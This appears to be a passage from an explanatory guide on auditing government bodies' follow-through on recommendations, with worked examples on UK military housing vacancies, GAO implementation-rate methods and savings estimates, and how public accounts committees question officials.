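The ministry says that it keeps some homes free so that families can move, that others are being repaired, and that some are empty because of "a historic lack of funding or clear strategy". The first two reasons are fair, but its housing managers already allow a 10% margin for moves and maintenance, the same as the committee's limit, so these reasons don't explain why more than 10% of homes are empty.

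More than half the military family homes in Northern Ireland are empty, because the ministry cannot sell surplus houses inside the secure perimeters of its bases. But only 1.9% of the homes are in Northern Ireland, so leaving them out would lower the March 2026 vacancy rate from 19.7% to about 19%.

The terms of the deal with Annington are a better but still partial excuse. The National Audit Office explains that if the ministry improved a home, Annington would benefit, either through higher rent or when the ministry handed the home back. The ministry therefore had little financial reason to repair an empty house. But it was always responsible for maintenance, and it chose to do only essential work, mostly after something had broken.

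The other way to reduce the number was to hand homes back. Under a 2019 agreement, the ministry had to return 375 homes a year. At that pace, getting from the September 2025 figures down to 10% would have taken about twelve and a half years, even if every home returned had been empty.

The ministry completed its purchase of 36,347 of the homes in January 2025, for £5.99 billion. This gave it much more control over them, and the NAO judged it good value compared with continuing to rent. The purchase did not fill any of the empty homes. In the December 2025 update, the government presented the purchase as an opportunity and referred to its new Defence Housing Strategy. It expected empty homes to "reduce over time" until the ministry had the correct number for its operational needs. In describing the strategy, the government did not mention the 10% or give a year for reaching it. The ministry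 itself will apparently decide what the correct number is.

The Committee of Public Accounts returned to military housing in September 2026. Its announcement, *MoD to face questions on Annington homes deal and military housing budget* (2026), listed as topics the lessons of the deal, the ministry's delay in trying to improve it, the security of the housing budget, and whether the ministry had the skills to deliver its strategy, but did not list empty homes.

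Forces News' *MOD officials admit failings in defence housing over past 40 years* reports that the chief executive of the ministry's property organisation told the committee, "We have a plan." A colleague said that a new body, the Defence Housing Service, would in its first year publish its plan for improving the homes. If the service starts in April 2027, as officials hope, the plan could appear as late as March 2028. The plan is about the quality of the homes, so it isn't strictly the one that the committee requested in 2018, but the ministry can't fill many of the empty homes until it has repaired them.

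The government itself published the number of empty homes and did not mark the recommendation as implemented. This self-report was enough to show that the recommendation had not been met, because the committee had put a number in it.

### Signs that a recommendation is complete only on paper

The more worrying cases are those in which a body declares success and little has changed. Some signs are visible from the published record:

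- The target date keeps moving. One move with a good reason is normal, and departments are supposed to tell the committee about it. In May 2026, for example, the Ministry of Defence (2026) wrote to the committee with a revised timeline for recommendations on the condition of government properties. A late date only shows that the work is late. It is more suspicious when the new date comes with a vaguer description of the work.
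- The action has changed. The easiest way to spot this is to put the latest update next to the original recommendation. In the housing case, "at most, 10%" had become "right-sizing" by December 2025.
- The body offers a plan in place of a result. This is harder to object to if the auditor or committee asked for a plan. The committee would have done better to recommend that the ministry reduce empty homes to 10%, and to ask for the plan only as early evidence that it was trying.
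- The body says that events have overtaken the recommendation. Sometimes they have, since a programme that no longer exists doesn't need better controls. What matters is whether the original problem is still there. The ministry could have argued that a recommendation from a report on the Annington contract lapsed when it bought the homes back, but it would still have had more than 8,000 empty homes.

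Officials can also reach a target by changing what they count. Suppose the ministry decided that 5,200 of its 9,400 empty homes were "awaiting works" and removed them from the figures. It would then have 4,200 empty homes out of 42,500, or 9.9%, without housing any more families. An auditor should therefore ask for the definitions along with the percentage, and recalculate the latest figure using the definitions that applied when the body accepted the recommendation.

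HM Treasury's progress reports make some of these checks fairly easy, because they print the committee's original wording and the original target date beside the latest update, but they don't list any target dates set in between. A reader in December 2025 would have had to open the eleven earlier reports to find out how many times the ministry had moved its deadline for the empty homes.

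## Calculating and reading an implementation rate

Audit offices usually summarize their checks on individual recommendations as an implementation rate, the share of a group of recommendations that audited bodies have carried out by a certain date. GAO publishes one every year, and the latest is 78%. To interpret that figure, a reader has to know which recommendations are in the group, how long the agencies had to act, and how GAO treated the recommendations it had given up on.

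### The formula

The calculation follows a cohort, meaning all the recommendations an office issued in one year:

> Implementation rate = recommendations from year *t* that bodies had implemented by the end of year *t + k*, divided by all the recommendations issued in year *t*

Here *k* is the waiting time in years. In GAO's *Performance and Accountability Report* for fiscal 2025, *k* is five, so the rate is the percentage of recommendations from fiscal 2020 that agencies had implemented by the end of fiscal 2025. (The US government's fiscal year ends on 30 September.)

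The waiting time matters because some agencies are very slow. In 2016 GAO reported that student loan borrowers, especially those in the Pacific time zone, had trouble reaching the call centres of the companies that handle their loans, and it recommended that the Department of Education set a minimum standard for opening hours. The department did so in October 2024, and GAO listed the change among its achievements for fiscal 2025. But in 2020 GAO was measuring each year's recommendations after four years, so this one must have been among the 23% that agencies had not implemented by the end of that fiscal year, and no later rate will include it.

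For any one cohort, a longer wait can raise the rate but will hardly ever lower it, because a recommendation recorded as implemented normally keeps that status. A rate measured after a short wait is more informative about the officials currently in charge, but it counts genuine work that is still under way as failure. After a long wait, the rate may reflect promises made by people who have since left.

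An office also has to decide what to do with recommendations it has stopped tracking although nobody implemented them, perhaps because the programme ended. Suppose an office issued 100 recommendations. Five years later, bodies had implemented 70, the office had closed 12 as no longer relevant, and 18 were still open, 6 of them partly done. The office could then report any of these rates:

| Method | Calculation | Rate |
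|---|---|---|
| Implemented, out of all issued | 70 ÷ 100 | 70% |
| Fully or partly implemented, out of all issued | 76 ÷ 100 | 76% |
| Implemented, leaving out those closed as no longer relevant | 70 ÷ 88 | 80% |
| Closed for any reason, out of all issued | 82 ÷ 100 | 82% |
| Implemented, out of those closed | 70 ÷ 82 | 85% |

Under GAO's published definition, a recommendation counts only when the agency has fully implemented it. This matches the top row, which gives the lowest figure. The numerator is fairly reliable because GAO's staff must verify what the agency says it did, for example by obtaining documents or checking its databases, and a senior executive and GAO's quality assurance office then review the decision to count the recommendation.

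GAO uses a looser method for its series on duplication and cost savings in government. According to its *Fiscal Year 2027 Performance Plan*, it has made 2,148 proposals in the series since 2011. By March 2026, Congress and agencies had fully addressed 1,538 of them (72%) and partially addressed another 124. GAO gives the combined figure, 77%, first. That happens to equal its implementation rate for fiscal 2025, but the implementation rate covers one year's recommendations and ignores partial work, while the series figure includes partial work and covers proposals of very different ages.

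The rate also depends on how auditors divide their recommendations, because each one counts equally. Suppose three agencies need to share data and two of them do so. If the auditors wrote one joint recommendation, the rate is zero out of one. If they wrote one for each agency, it is two out of three. An office that starts splitting its recommendations this way can raise its rate even if agencies behave as before.

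### GAO's rate from 2020 to 2026

GAO's *Performance and Accountability Report* for fiscal 2026 came out on 16 November 2026, and the results table on GAO's *Performance* page gives the new rate. Here is the whole series, with the year in which GAO issued each group of recommendations:

| Rate for fiscal year | Recommendations from | Waiting time | Implemented |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 2016 | 4 years | 77% |
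| 2021 | 2017 | 4 years | 76% |
| 2022 | 2018 | 4 years | 77% |
| 2023 | 2019 | 4 years | 75% |
| 2024 | 2020 | 4 years | 70% |
| 2025 | 2020 | 5 years | 77% |
| 2026 | 2021 | 5 years | 78% |

The 70% for 2024 and the 77% for 2025 in the last column describe the same recommendations, so the rise isn't a recovery from one cohort to the next. GAO changed the waiting time from four years to five in fiscal 2025, so it measured the 2020 cohort twice. For every 1,000 recommendations in that cohort, agencies had implemented 700 after four years and about 70 more by the end of the fifth. The other 230 were still outstanding or abandoned.

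GAO disclosed the change in notes to its tables. It explained that agencies keep working on recommendations in the fifth year, and that past cohorts had gained an average of four percentage points between the fourth year and the fifth. It therefore expected the 2020 cohort to reach 74%, but the actual rate was 77%.

The 2020 cohort probably still did worse than earlier cohorts. The cohorts of 2016 to 2019 averaged about 76% after four years. If they also gained the usual four points in their fifth year, they reached about 80%, three points above the 2020 cohort. This estimate is rough because the average gain may not apply to those years.

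GAO's explanation for the weak 2020 cohort is that the government's problems have become more complex and often involve several agencies, which fits Deloitte's finding that recommendations requiring coordination did worse. The pandemic may also have played a part, although GAO does not mention it in this context. GAO issued these recommendations between October 2019 and September 2020, and a delay while many agencies dealt with the pandemic would explain both the low rate after four years and the unusually large gain in the fifth. The rates alone can't show which explanation is right.

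GAO kept its target at 80% when it added a year to the wait before calculating its implementation rate. The rate had been at least three points below the target in each of the previous five years, and the extra year brought it about four points closer without any agency having to do more. GAO still missed the target in both 2025 and 2026.

The 2026 rate is the first that is directly comparable with the one before, because both cover five years. It is one point higher. GAO has made almost 30,000 recommendations since fiscal 2008, or about 1,650 a year, so one point is about 16 or 17 recommendations, too few to show a trend. It would help if GAO published the four-year and five-year rates side by side. The four-year rate for the 2021 cohort would show whether the 70% was a one-off.

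GAO also describes its record in looser terms. GAO (2026) put the share of recommendations that agencies typically implement at "over 75%", while its performance plan for 2027 gives "more than 70 percent" for agencies and Congress together. Both are true, but neither has a waiting time, so nobody could use them to check whether the rate is improving.

### Differences between agencies, and Congress's own backlog

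The government-wide rate doesn't show the large differences between departments. Each year GAO writes to the heads of most departments about their "priority" recommendations, the open ones it thinks deserve the head's personal attention because, for example, they could save a lot of money or fix a major programme. The letters also give the department's overall rate.

GAO's *Priority Open Recommendations* (2026) for the Department of Defense reports an implementation rate of 67%, against 77% for the government as a whole. The 2024 edition reported 69% against 75%. The gap grew from six points to ten, even though the later figures allowed the department an extra year to act.

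Defense has enough recommendations to affect the overall rate. It had 1,567 open in July 2026, and the government and Congress together had 5,767 open the previous October. If Defense received between a fifth and a quarter of the recommendations GAO issued in 2020, the other agencies together must have implemented about 80% of theirs. They would have met GAO's target, and Defense would account for nearly all of the shortfall. That would not prove that Defense is badly run, because many of its recommendations concern weapons programmes that take decades, and a department with simpler programmes would find it easier to get a high rate.

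GAO also makes recommendations to Congress, which it calls "matters for congressional consideration". GAO reported in May 2026 that it had made more than 1,150 of them since 2000, that nearly 80% had closed, and that 277 remained open. The closure figure includes both matters that Congress acted on and matters that were no longer valid because circumstances had changed, so it isn't an implementation rate, even though it resembles GAO's target for agencies.

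In the year or so before that report, Congress fully addressed 11 matters, and none were closed as invalid. At that pace it would take 25 years to clear the 277 open matters, even if GAO never added another. More than half had been open for over five years. The oldest dates from 2001, when GAO suggested that Congress commission a panel to study how the government organises food safety. Members had introduced bills that would at least partly address 103 of the open matters, but a bill counts towards addressing a matter only if Congress passes it.

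So GAO has more success with agencies than with Congress, which it works for. An agency can often implement a recommendation by changing its own procedures, whereas Congress usually has to pass a law. Some of the largest savings would also come from cutting payments that hospitals, farmers or insurers want to keep.

### Whether easy recommendations fill the numerator

A body that wants a good rate has an incentive to start with the easiest recommendations. For example, auditors might make five recommendations to the public investment fund with the automated manager. Four are to publish its risk policy, update its register of interests, send its quarterly reports sooner and train its board members. The fifth is to make the trading system block any order that would put more than 5% of the fund into one company. If the fund does the first four and puts off the last, its implementation rate is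 80%, the same as GAO's target, but the manager can keep putting more than 5% of the fund into one company.

GAO's priority letters offer some evidence on whether this happens in practice. These figures come from the letters to three departments, by way of GAO's *Priority Open Recommendations* (2026) and reports on the news site Legis1 (2026):

| Department | Overall rate | Priority recommendations, spring 2025 | Implemented by mid-2026 | Removed from the list without being implemented |
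|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense | 67% | 79 | 17 | 16 |
| Energy | 73% | 30 | 5 | 2 |
| Veterans Affairs | 88% | 29 | 2 | 0 |

Veterans Affairs, the department with the best overall rate, made the least progress on its priority recommendations. It implemented 2 of 29 in a year, and the unfinished work includes an electronic health records system that has already cost billions of dollars. Legis1 reported that NASA had made no progress on any of its four in a year. Together, the four bodies implemented 24 of 142, or 17%, in a little over a year.

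This apparently poor record is partly a result of how GAO chooses the list. A recommendation can be on it only if the agency has not yet implemented it, so those that agencies dealt with quickly never appear or soon drop out. The figures suggest that a high overall rate can coexist with very slow progress on the most important recommendations, but they do not show that agencies choose easy recommendations to improve their rates.

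A fairer test would follow a cohort of priority recommendations. GAO could take every recommendation from its 2020 reports that it ever marked as a priority, including those it later took off the list, and calculate the share that agencies had implemented by 2025. If that share was close to 77%, the worry about easy recommendations would be much weaker.

The Defense figures also show why a shrinking list can mislead. The department's priority list fell from 79 to 53, even with 7 additions. But of the 33 recommendations that left the list, GAO removed 16 that the department had not implemented. GAO may have had good reasons, since priorities change. Counting all 33 as progress would give a rate of 42% of the original 79, but the department implemented only 22%.

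The auditors' own choices also affect the mix. GAO's new recommendations fell 36%, from 1,833 in fiscal 2025 to 1,173 in fiscal 2026. It published about the same number of products in both years (671 and 663), so recommendations per product fell from about 2.7 to 1.8. The 2025 figure was about a tenth above GAO's yearly average since 2008, and the 2026 figure is more than a quarter below it. A smaller staff might account for some of the fall, but GAO's 2026 budget cut staff by only about 6%.

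The effect on the rate will not appear until GAO reports on the 2025 cohort in 2030 and the 2026 cohort in 2031. The rate may fall if GAO cut minor recommendations that agencies would have implemented easily, or rise if it cut ambitious ones that agencies tend to resist. Neither change would be evidence of how the agencies performed, which is a reason to publish the number of recommendations next to the rate.

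### The money left on the table

Auditors can also estimate what unimplemented recommendations would be worth. In May 2026, GAO estimated that implementing all its open recommendations, including those to Congress, could bring the federal government between $132 billion and $251 billion in measurable financial benefits. A similar estimate in July 2024 was $106 billion to $208 billion.

GAO did not get these figures by adding up estimates for each recommendation, because most open recommendations don't have one. It used a Monte Carlo simulation, which works out a likely range by running the same uncertain process thousands of times. In outline, it went like this:

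1. GAO counted 5,767 open recommendations in October 2025.
2. It took its records of more than 38,000 closed recommendations and the benefits it had recorded since 2002, to see how often benefits occurred and how large they were.
3. It simulated an outcome for the open recommendations by drawing at random from that history, a technique called bootstrapping, and added up the total.
4. It repeated this until it had 10,000 totals, and reported the range that contained the middle 80% of them. The median was about $185 billion.

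A simpler case shows where the range comes from. Suppose an office has 1,000 open recommendations, and its history shows that 2 in every 100 save $1 billion each and the rest save nothing measurable. The most likely total is about $20 billion. But the number that save money will vary by chance, so the middle 80% of simulated totals runs from roughly $14 billion to $26 billion.

A range like this reflects chance variation, but it does much less to reflect the possibility that open recommendations differ from closed ones. They may well differ, since the open group includes everything that agencies and Congress have spent years avoiding. Those recommendations could be worth more than average, because large savings attract determined opponents, or less, because some are out of date. GAO also had trouble linking its databases of recommendations and benefits, which it had designed for different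 purposes. It tested several versions of the model to see how much such problems mattered.

The estimate also assumes that agencies and Congress would implement every recommendation, which has never happened. It is best read as the total potential benefit, and GAO says that actual benefits will depend on whether, how and when agencies and Congress act.

A single proposal could account for a large part of the potential savings. The Congressional Budget Office estimates that the government could save $156.9 billion over ten years if Medicare, the public health insurance scheme mainly for older people, paid the same for an office visit in a doctor's surgery as in a hospital outpatient department. That is more than the low end of GAO's range for all 5,767 recommendations. GAO warns that the two numbers come from different methods and will not match, but the comparison still shows how unevenly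 the savings are spread across recommendations. The proposal would need an act of Congress and would count as one recommendation.

GAO's savings are concentrated in the same way. The four largest items it listed for fiscal 2026 came to $36.4 billion, or 58% of the $62.5 billion in financial benefits it recorded that year. The implementation rate is therefore a poor guide to money saved. GAO estimated that if agencies implemented a further 10% of recommendations a year (ten percentage points on the rate), annual benefits could rise by $637 million to $11 billion. That is 1% to 18% of the 2026 total, depending on which extra recommendations agencies implemented.

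### What the rate leaves out

An audit can change what a government does without anyone implementing a recommendation. Three of the five largest new benefits that GAO highlighted for fiscal 2025 came about this way. The Pentagon cut the cost of a classified programme by about $4 billion after GAO briefed congressional committees orally on the programme's risks. Congress reduced the defence budget request by $2 billion, partly because GAO's unpublished analysis had shown that the department was not spending all its money. Congress also declined to pay for another frigate, saving about $1 billion, after GAO reported that the Navy had started building the first one before finishing the design. The implementation rate therefore measures only part of GAO's influence.

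To claim credit for a benefit, GAO staff must document a cause-and-effect link between GAO's work and the benefit, and the agency or Congress must have substantially completed the action. GAO must usually make the claim within two fiscal years of the action. The value claimed is net of costs, usually comes from an outside source such as the Congressional Budget Office, and can normally cover no more than five years.

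These rules prevent the most obvious exaggeration, but they can't show what would have happened without the audit. The largest benefit in 2025 was $16.6 billion that the Small Business Administration saved by refusing ineligible or fraudulent applications for pandemic loans. GAO had told the agency in 2021 that its controls were too weak and recommended a plan for overseeing the loans. That probably helped, but an agency losing billions to fraud would have been under pressure to tighten its checks anyway. GAO's own staff judge how much of the $16.6 billion to credit to GAO.

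The British officials who told the NAO that it helps bring about beneficial change may have been thinking of effects that no tracker would record, such as a manager fixing a problem because the auditors were coming. But their answers don't show how much changed, and some officials may have been polite. Measuring the effect of audits convincingly would need a comparison. For example, an audit office with 40 similar bodies could pick 20 at random to audit, then measure the same outcome in all 40 two years later. Performance audits rarely cover subjects with that many similar bodies, which is one reason why the evidence on their effects is weaker than the precise percentages suggest.

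GAO's financial benefits and its implementation rate do not necessarily move together. Its recorded benefits for each dollar spent on the agency fell from $76 in fiscal 2024 to $68 in fiscal 2025, while its implementation rate appeared to rise by seven points. This can happen because the benefits recorded in one year can come from recommendations made in many different years.

### Comparing one audit office with another

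Implementation rates probably differ between audit offices more because of method than because of performance, so ranking GAO's 78% against figures from Britain, Canada, Australia or the European Union could be misleading.

The 96% figure from Britain's NAO is the share of recommendations accepted. The NAO's tracker also records implementation, but at the September 2026 update the recommendations in it ranged from a few months to more than seven years old. Dividing the number implemented by the total would give a figure that looks like GAO's rate, but the total would include many recommendations that nobody could reasonably have finished yet.

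A made-up office shows how much this matters. Suppose that it issues the same number of recommendations every year, and that bodies have always implemented 20% of them after one year, 40% after two, 55% after three, 65% after four and 70% after five. Depending on the method, the office could publish any of these:

- 70%, if it follows GAO and reports on a cohort after five years.
- 50%, if it reports on everything from the past five years together, because that is the average of the five figures.
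- 52%, if it uses the same mixed method but issued 36% fewer recommendations in the latest year, as GAO did in 2026. Fewer recent recommendations means fewer unfinished ones.
- 73%, if it goes back to the five-year cohort but leaves out the 4% of recommendations that bodies rejected.
- 88%, if it accepts the bodies' own word that they have finished, and one in five of those claims is wrong.

The bodies did the same work in every case. A rate from another country is therefore useful for comparison only if we also know how old the recommendations are, how rejected and closed ones were counted, and who decided that each one was finished. Even then, the offices may be making different kinds of recommendation. An office that asks a ministry to update its guidance will get a higher rate than one that asks it to rebuild its payment system, even though the second office may be doing more good.

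## Taking an unresolved recommendation to a public accounts committee

An audit office has used most of its power once it has published its report and recorded that a body has not acted. A public accounts committee can go further by making the official in charge explain the delay in public.

### From choosing a report to recalling a witness

The British committee has up to 16 MPs and usually works from NAO reports, but it does not take up all of them. Staddon cites 2009 research by Dunleavy and colleagues in which 72% of NAO reports reached the committee. Members were less keen on reports that covered several departments because they tended to find them too abstract. The committee's time is also limited. In Civil Service World's *Select few* (2026), its chair, Geoffrey Clifton-Brown, says it usually gets through two evidence sessions and two reports a week.

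Members need a reason to return to an old recommendation, and anyone can try to give them one by sending written evidence. In autumn 2026 the Public Accounts Committee had follow-up inquiries open on the benefits department and on electronic monitoring, and it was accepting evidence on monitoring until 16 November. The most useful submission would probably be a single page with the recommendation's original wording, the deadline the department missed and the latest figure.

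Before a hearing, NAO staff brief the members on the report. The committee then calls the accounting officer, who is nearly always the department's permanent secretary. The Treasury created this role in 1872. According to *Parliamentary scrutiny of public spending*, accounting officers answer directly to Parliament rather than through ministers, and they cannot share the responsibility unless the Treasury agrees in advance. They also answer for money their predecessors spent. The committee rarely holds a hearing without the accounting officer, and when it does, it often adjourns until they can attend.

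On major projects, the committee can also use the accounting officer's own assessment. Since about 2017, accounting officers have had to assess these projects against four tests: regularity (whether the spending is lawful), propriety, value for money and feasibility. Departments publish most of the assessments, or at least a summary, as the chair explained at a Public Accounts Committee (2022) hearing. Members can then compare the assessment the official signed with what happened.

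A hearing can take less than an hour or more than three. Witnesses do not usually make opening statements, and one or two members often lead the questioning. Because the department has already agreed the facts in the NAO's report, officials are not supposed to produce surprise evidence against it. An official who doesn't have a figure to hand should send it within a working week. Officials can correct slips in the transcript but not the substance of what they said. Deliberately misleading the committee or refusing to attend can be a contempt of Parliament. The committee can take evidence on oath but seldom does.

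NAO staff write the first draft of the committee's report, which goes to the committee's clerk and then to the chair. The chair proposes it and the members agree it. Staddon wrote in 2015 that the members had not formally voted against one another over a report since the 1960s. Unanimity is valuable for an unresolved recommendation because it means the government's own MPs have endorsed the criticism. If the members split, the majority's text still becomes the report, but ministers can quote the dissenters.

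The government's reply is due two months after the report. A department that will miss the deadline must write to the chair to explain why, and the committee can recall its accounting officer at short notice. The Treasury then reports on progress twice a year. If the chair is unhappy with the pace, Clifton-Brown says, the committee can write to the department, recall it for another session or bid for a debate in the House of Commons.

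A letter is often enough to clarify a vague reply. In December 2025 the committee recommended that the Treasury make permanent secretaries explicitly accountable for knowing what their services cost. The Treasury planned to write to all accounting officers. According to a summary in Beyond the Vote's *Letter to the Permanent Secretary to HM Treasury* (2026), the chair wrote in April to ask for an assurance that the Treasury's letter would set requirements, not just expectations. The wording matters because an official could meet an expectation by trying to find out the costs, without succeeding.

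Being recalled is more of a threat to departments. By 2015 the committee was holding recall sessions twice a year to check whether departments had implemented its recommendations, and it planned to choose some of the reports at random so that no department could assume members had forgotten its case.

### Why officials dislike it

The committee cannot fine or dismiss a witness, yet Staddon quotes one scholar saying it could make "even the most exalted permanent Secretary" tremble, and another who found that departments made every effort to reduce their permanent secretary's appearances before it. These are observers' impressions, from 1989 and 1979. They are believable, but making a permanent secretary nervous does not necessarily improve how the department is run.

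Part of the discomfort of a hearing is personal. A department can normally reply through a minister or a press office, but at a hearing one named person has to answer follow-up questions, usually on a live stream, with the auditor a few seats away. Journalists use the clips, and the chair often gives interviews when the report comes out. The committee can also hold another hearing, so if a witness promises a result by the spring, members can ask about it in the autumn.

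The Treasury's presence makes a hearing harder for the department. The Treasury Officer of Accounts attends every hearing and, in exceptional cases, may disagree with the department in front of the committee. The Treasury also appoints the main accounting officers and limits what departments can spend without its approval, so a department admits its mistakes in front of the people who control its budget. This helps when the recommendation would save money, but may not when it would cost money, because the Treasury also coordinates the government's replies and one of its ministers has to approve them.

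The Treasury's guidance rightly advises officials to acknowledge failings where appropriate, but apologising for other people's mistakes is easy and can make a hearing more comfortable. At the military housing hearing in September 2026, Forces News reported, officials said that problems from the past 40 years would take time to fix. Few of the people responsible over those decades can still have been in post.

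The committee can respond by calling back the officials who made the decisions. Under Margaret Hodge, who became chair in 2010, it began to question civil servants about jobs they had since left. Gus O'Donnell, a former head of the civil service, criticised the committee's treatment of officials after it made one of them give evidence on oath. He had a point, because frightened officials may give guarded answers and avoid sensible risks. But if officials no longer have to answer for a decision once they change jobs, the easiest way to deal with a difficult recommendation is to wait for a promotion. Calling them back seems justified when they set the missed deadline themselves. Parliament already protects candid witnesses, since a department may not discipline anyone for the evidence they give.

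### Design choices

David McGee's *The Overseers* (2002), written for the Commonwealth Parliamentary Association, is an early comparative study of public accounts committees. Rick Stapenhurst, Riccardo Pelizzo and colleagues built on it in *Scrutinizing public expenditures*, using a questionnaire that the World Bank Institute sent to 51 national and regional parliaments. They concluded that a committee does best when it keeps to the government's finances and stays out of policy, can examine all past and present spending, and can check whether the government has acted on its recommendations. The answers came from the parliaments themselves, so these conclusions are closer to experienced opinion than to proof.

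**An opposition chair.** Staddon cites McGee's figure that 67% of chairs across the Commonwealth were opposition members. The House of Commons requires an opposition chair. An opposition politician has a motive to keep asking about a missed deadline, while a government that chose the chair could keep awkward reports off the agenda. The same motive can tempt a chair to use the committee for party purposes. Since 2010 the whole House has elected the chair by secret ballot, so a candidate usually needs votes from the government side, which probably discourages the most partisan candidates.

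A Treasury minister is by convention a member of the British committee and receives its agendas but never attends, according to the *Committee of Public Accounts (Public Accounts Committee)* section of Erskine May, the standard guide to parliamentary procedure. The committee prefers to question officials rather than ministers because it examines how well officials carried out a policy, not whether the policy was wise. This focus is a large part of why members of rival parties can agree.

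The drawback appears when a recommendation needs a new law or a minister's decision. In September 2026 the acting head of the Cayman Islands finance ministry told the territory's committee that many of his unfinished recommendations depended on reforms beyond his ministry, and that he could not give precise dates for some of them. He was probably right, and more questioning would not have produced a date. A committee that gets this answer needs to be able to call the minister or pass the matter to a committee that can.

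**Powers over people, papers and money.** The British House of Commons lets its Public Accounts Committee send for "persons, papers and records". For an unresolved recommendation, papers may matter more than witnesses, because a witness can convincingly describe a new control that does not exist. The committee also has an unusual power over money. If a department overspends, the Commons cannot approve the excess under its usual procedure until the committee reports that it has no objection. The committee has no similar power over a department that ignores a recommendation.

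**Staff.** In Britain the NAO does much of the committee's staff work, and in 2013 about a tenth of its costs went on supporting Parliament. In most other countries the committee's own staff draft its reports, which costs more but makes the committee less dependent on the auditor's view of the case. *Self-reflections from Public Accounts Committees, Two Years On* (2021), published by CPA UK, the British branch of the Commonwealth Parliamentary Association, sets a minimum of a clerk and research staff. CPA UK asked committees to rate themselves against a set of benchmarks, and 52 did so between 2018 and early 2020. They gave their lowest ratings to their budgets, as did the 19 that later repeated the exercise. Committees have an obvious reason to rate their budgets low, but they also rated follow-up second lowest, which reflects badly on their own work.

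**Public hearings.** CPA UK's benchmarks require hearings to be open to the press and public unless there is a good reason to close them. The committee cannot impose penalties, so a closed hearing loses most of its power to make officials act. A committee examining an investment fund, as Malaysia's did with 1MDB, may need to close part of a hearing to discuss holdings that other traders could exploit. It could still ask in public whether the fund had broken its limits, and how often, and take the names of the companies in private.

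An agreement between the British government and the public accounts committee gives the government two months to reply to the committee's reports. The Cayman Islands, a British territory in the Caribbean, has a seemingly stronger rule, a three-month limit in its parliament's standing orders. But its government has delivered only three of the 33 replies due since 2015 on time, according to the Office of the Auditor General's *Auditor General disappointed with the Government's slow action on key recommendations* (2026). In London, a small Treasury team requests draft replies as soon as the committee reports and holds departments to a timetable, which probably does more to get replies in on time than a stricter rule would.

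A committee that takes its subjects from the auditor's reports starts with agreed facts and is harder to accuse of picking targets for party reasons. Under CPA UK's benchmarks, a committee need only be able to choose its subjects without direction from the government. The British committee mostly works from NAO reports but can choose other subjects, as it did when it questioned Starbucks, Google and Amazon about tax. That freedom is useful for unresolved recommendations, because the auditor may not publish anything new on the subject for years, and a committee that waits for a new report may never return to it.

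### How committees fail

The most visible failure is that committees examine old accounts. Even Britain's committee reported on the 2023–24 accounts of the whole public sector in March 2026, 23 months after the year ended. One late set of accounts is a nuisance, but when several years pile up, members spend their hearings on officials who have moved and programmes that have closed, and do not reach current spending. An outsider can spot this by comparing the year of the accounts with the date of the hearing.

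Partisan splits show up in committee votes. In April 2011 India's committee divided over its chair's draft report on the sale of mobile phone licences, a scandal that was damaging the government. The chair, from the main opposition party, could start the inquiry but needed votes from some of the government's MPs to have the report adopted. Eleven of the 21 members voted to reject the draft, largely on party lines, and it never became the committee's report.

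Low attendance is easier to miss, because the transcript of a hearing with five members can still look respectable. The British committee needs only four members to proceed, and before 2010 it expected members to attend only half its sessions. Attendance has since risen sharply. Staddon links the rise to the election of committee members, the committee's higher profile, and a Commons rule that members who attend less than 60% of meetings should lose their seats. Attendance matters for follow-up because a member who missed the first hearing is unlikely to notice that a witness has changed the promise at the second.

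Without follow-up, governments can stop replying, as in the Cayman Islands, where by March 2026 the government had tabled no replies to the committee for almost two years. Its replies since 2015 that were late or missing were 18 months overdue on average, and 141 of the 249 outstanding recommendations were more than five years old. Replies can also be late where committees do follow up. The Northern Ireland Assembly's *Public Accounts Committee* (2026) page lists a January 2026 briefing on a delayed reply to one of the committee's follow-up reports.

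The Cayman committee then called in the senior officials, as CPA UK's benchmarks advise. Radio Cayman's *Summary of Public Accounts Committee Meeting* (2026) covers the first of two days in September, when the deputy governor promised that the government would table its seven overdue replies at the next meeting of parliament. Over the two days, four ministries and the health authority answered for 126 recommendations and appear to have described about 80 as complete. The auditor general had listed his own recommendations as outstanding less than six months earlier.

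The officials may have worked very hard that summer, finished much of the work long before without telling the auditor, or been generous about what counted as finished. The hearing alone could not settle which. Radio Cayman's account of the second day is a little worrying, because the finance ministry's witness moved several recommendations from "not accepted" to "in progress" while he was giving evidence. He may have changed his mind under questioning, which is what hearings are for, or he may have wanted to end an awkward exchange quickly. The committee can find out only by asking again.

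CPA UK's benchmarks call for a summary of findings and progress that leads to a debate in parliament, but some reports never reach one. According to the Cayman Islands Public Accounts Committee's *PAC 2025 2026 Annual Report* (2026), the committee received the auditor's report on the 2024 accounts on 1 October 2025 and had still not tabled it when it wrote its annual report the following year. The delay makes debate harder. It also gives the government more time to reply, because its three months begin only when the committee lays its own report and the auditor's. A parliament could prevent this extension by starting the three months when the auditor publishes.

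### Questions for a witness who says it is complete

The committee should send its main questions in advance and ask for the evidence at the same time. The British committee does not like to receive material that the NAO has not checked, and a witness who is surprised by a question can fairly offer to write later. With the evidence already checked, members can use the hearing for the difficult parts:

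- "Here is the recommendation as we wrote it. Which parts of it have you done?" Members should read the original aloud, because the witness will probably have brought the department's summary of it.
- "When did you finish, who decided that you had finished, and what did that person look at?" If the answer is a project manager and a progress report, nobody independent has checked.
- "What was the figure when you accepted this, and what is it now on the same definition?" The head of the Cayman health authority had a good answer of this kind. She told the committee that the number of medicines out of stock had fallen from 180 to 22. The Home Office would have found the question harder to answer about suppliers' profits on its asylum hotel contracts.
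- "When did the new control last stop something?" For the fund with the automated manager, the chief executive should be able to give the date of the last blocked order, or at least the result of a trial.
- "What did you decide not to do, and did you tell us at the time?" In Britain the answer should match a letter that the department has already sent to the committee.
- "If you say the wording gave you no finishing point, what would you accept as one?" Two Cayman officials made this complaint, and it may well have been fair. Members should agree an end state with the witness before the session closes, and put it in their report.
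- "Who will be in charge of this in two years' time, and will that person write to us if it lapses?" The witness may have moved on by then, so the committee should ask for the name of the post as well as the person.

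## Measuring what a public accounts committee adds

To measure what a public accounts committee adds, a researcher has to know what departments did about its recommendations and estimate what they would have done without the committee. A department that carries out a recommendation may fear another hearing, or it may have agreed with the auditor all along. There is reasonable evidence on what departments did, but much less on what they would have done otherwise.

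### What happened to the 2010–12 recommendations

The fullest study is British. *Does government implement recommendations from the Public Accounts Committee?* (Elston and Zhang, 2022) uses progress reports that the Treasury produced because the committee asked for them. In December 2010 the House of Commons passed a motion from Margaret Hodge, then the committee's chair. It called on the government to implement every recommendation that departments had accepted, and on ministers to make a statement to the House about any still unfinished a year later. The Treasury published the first progress report in January 2012.

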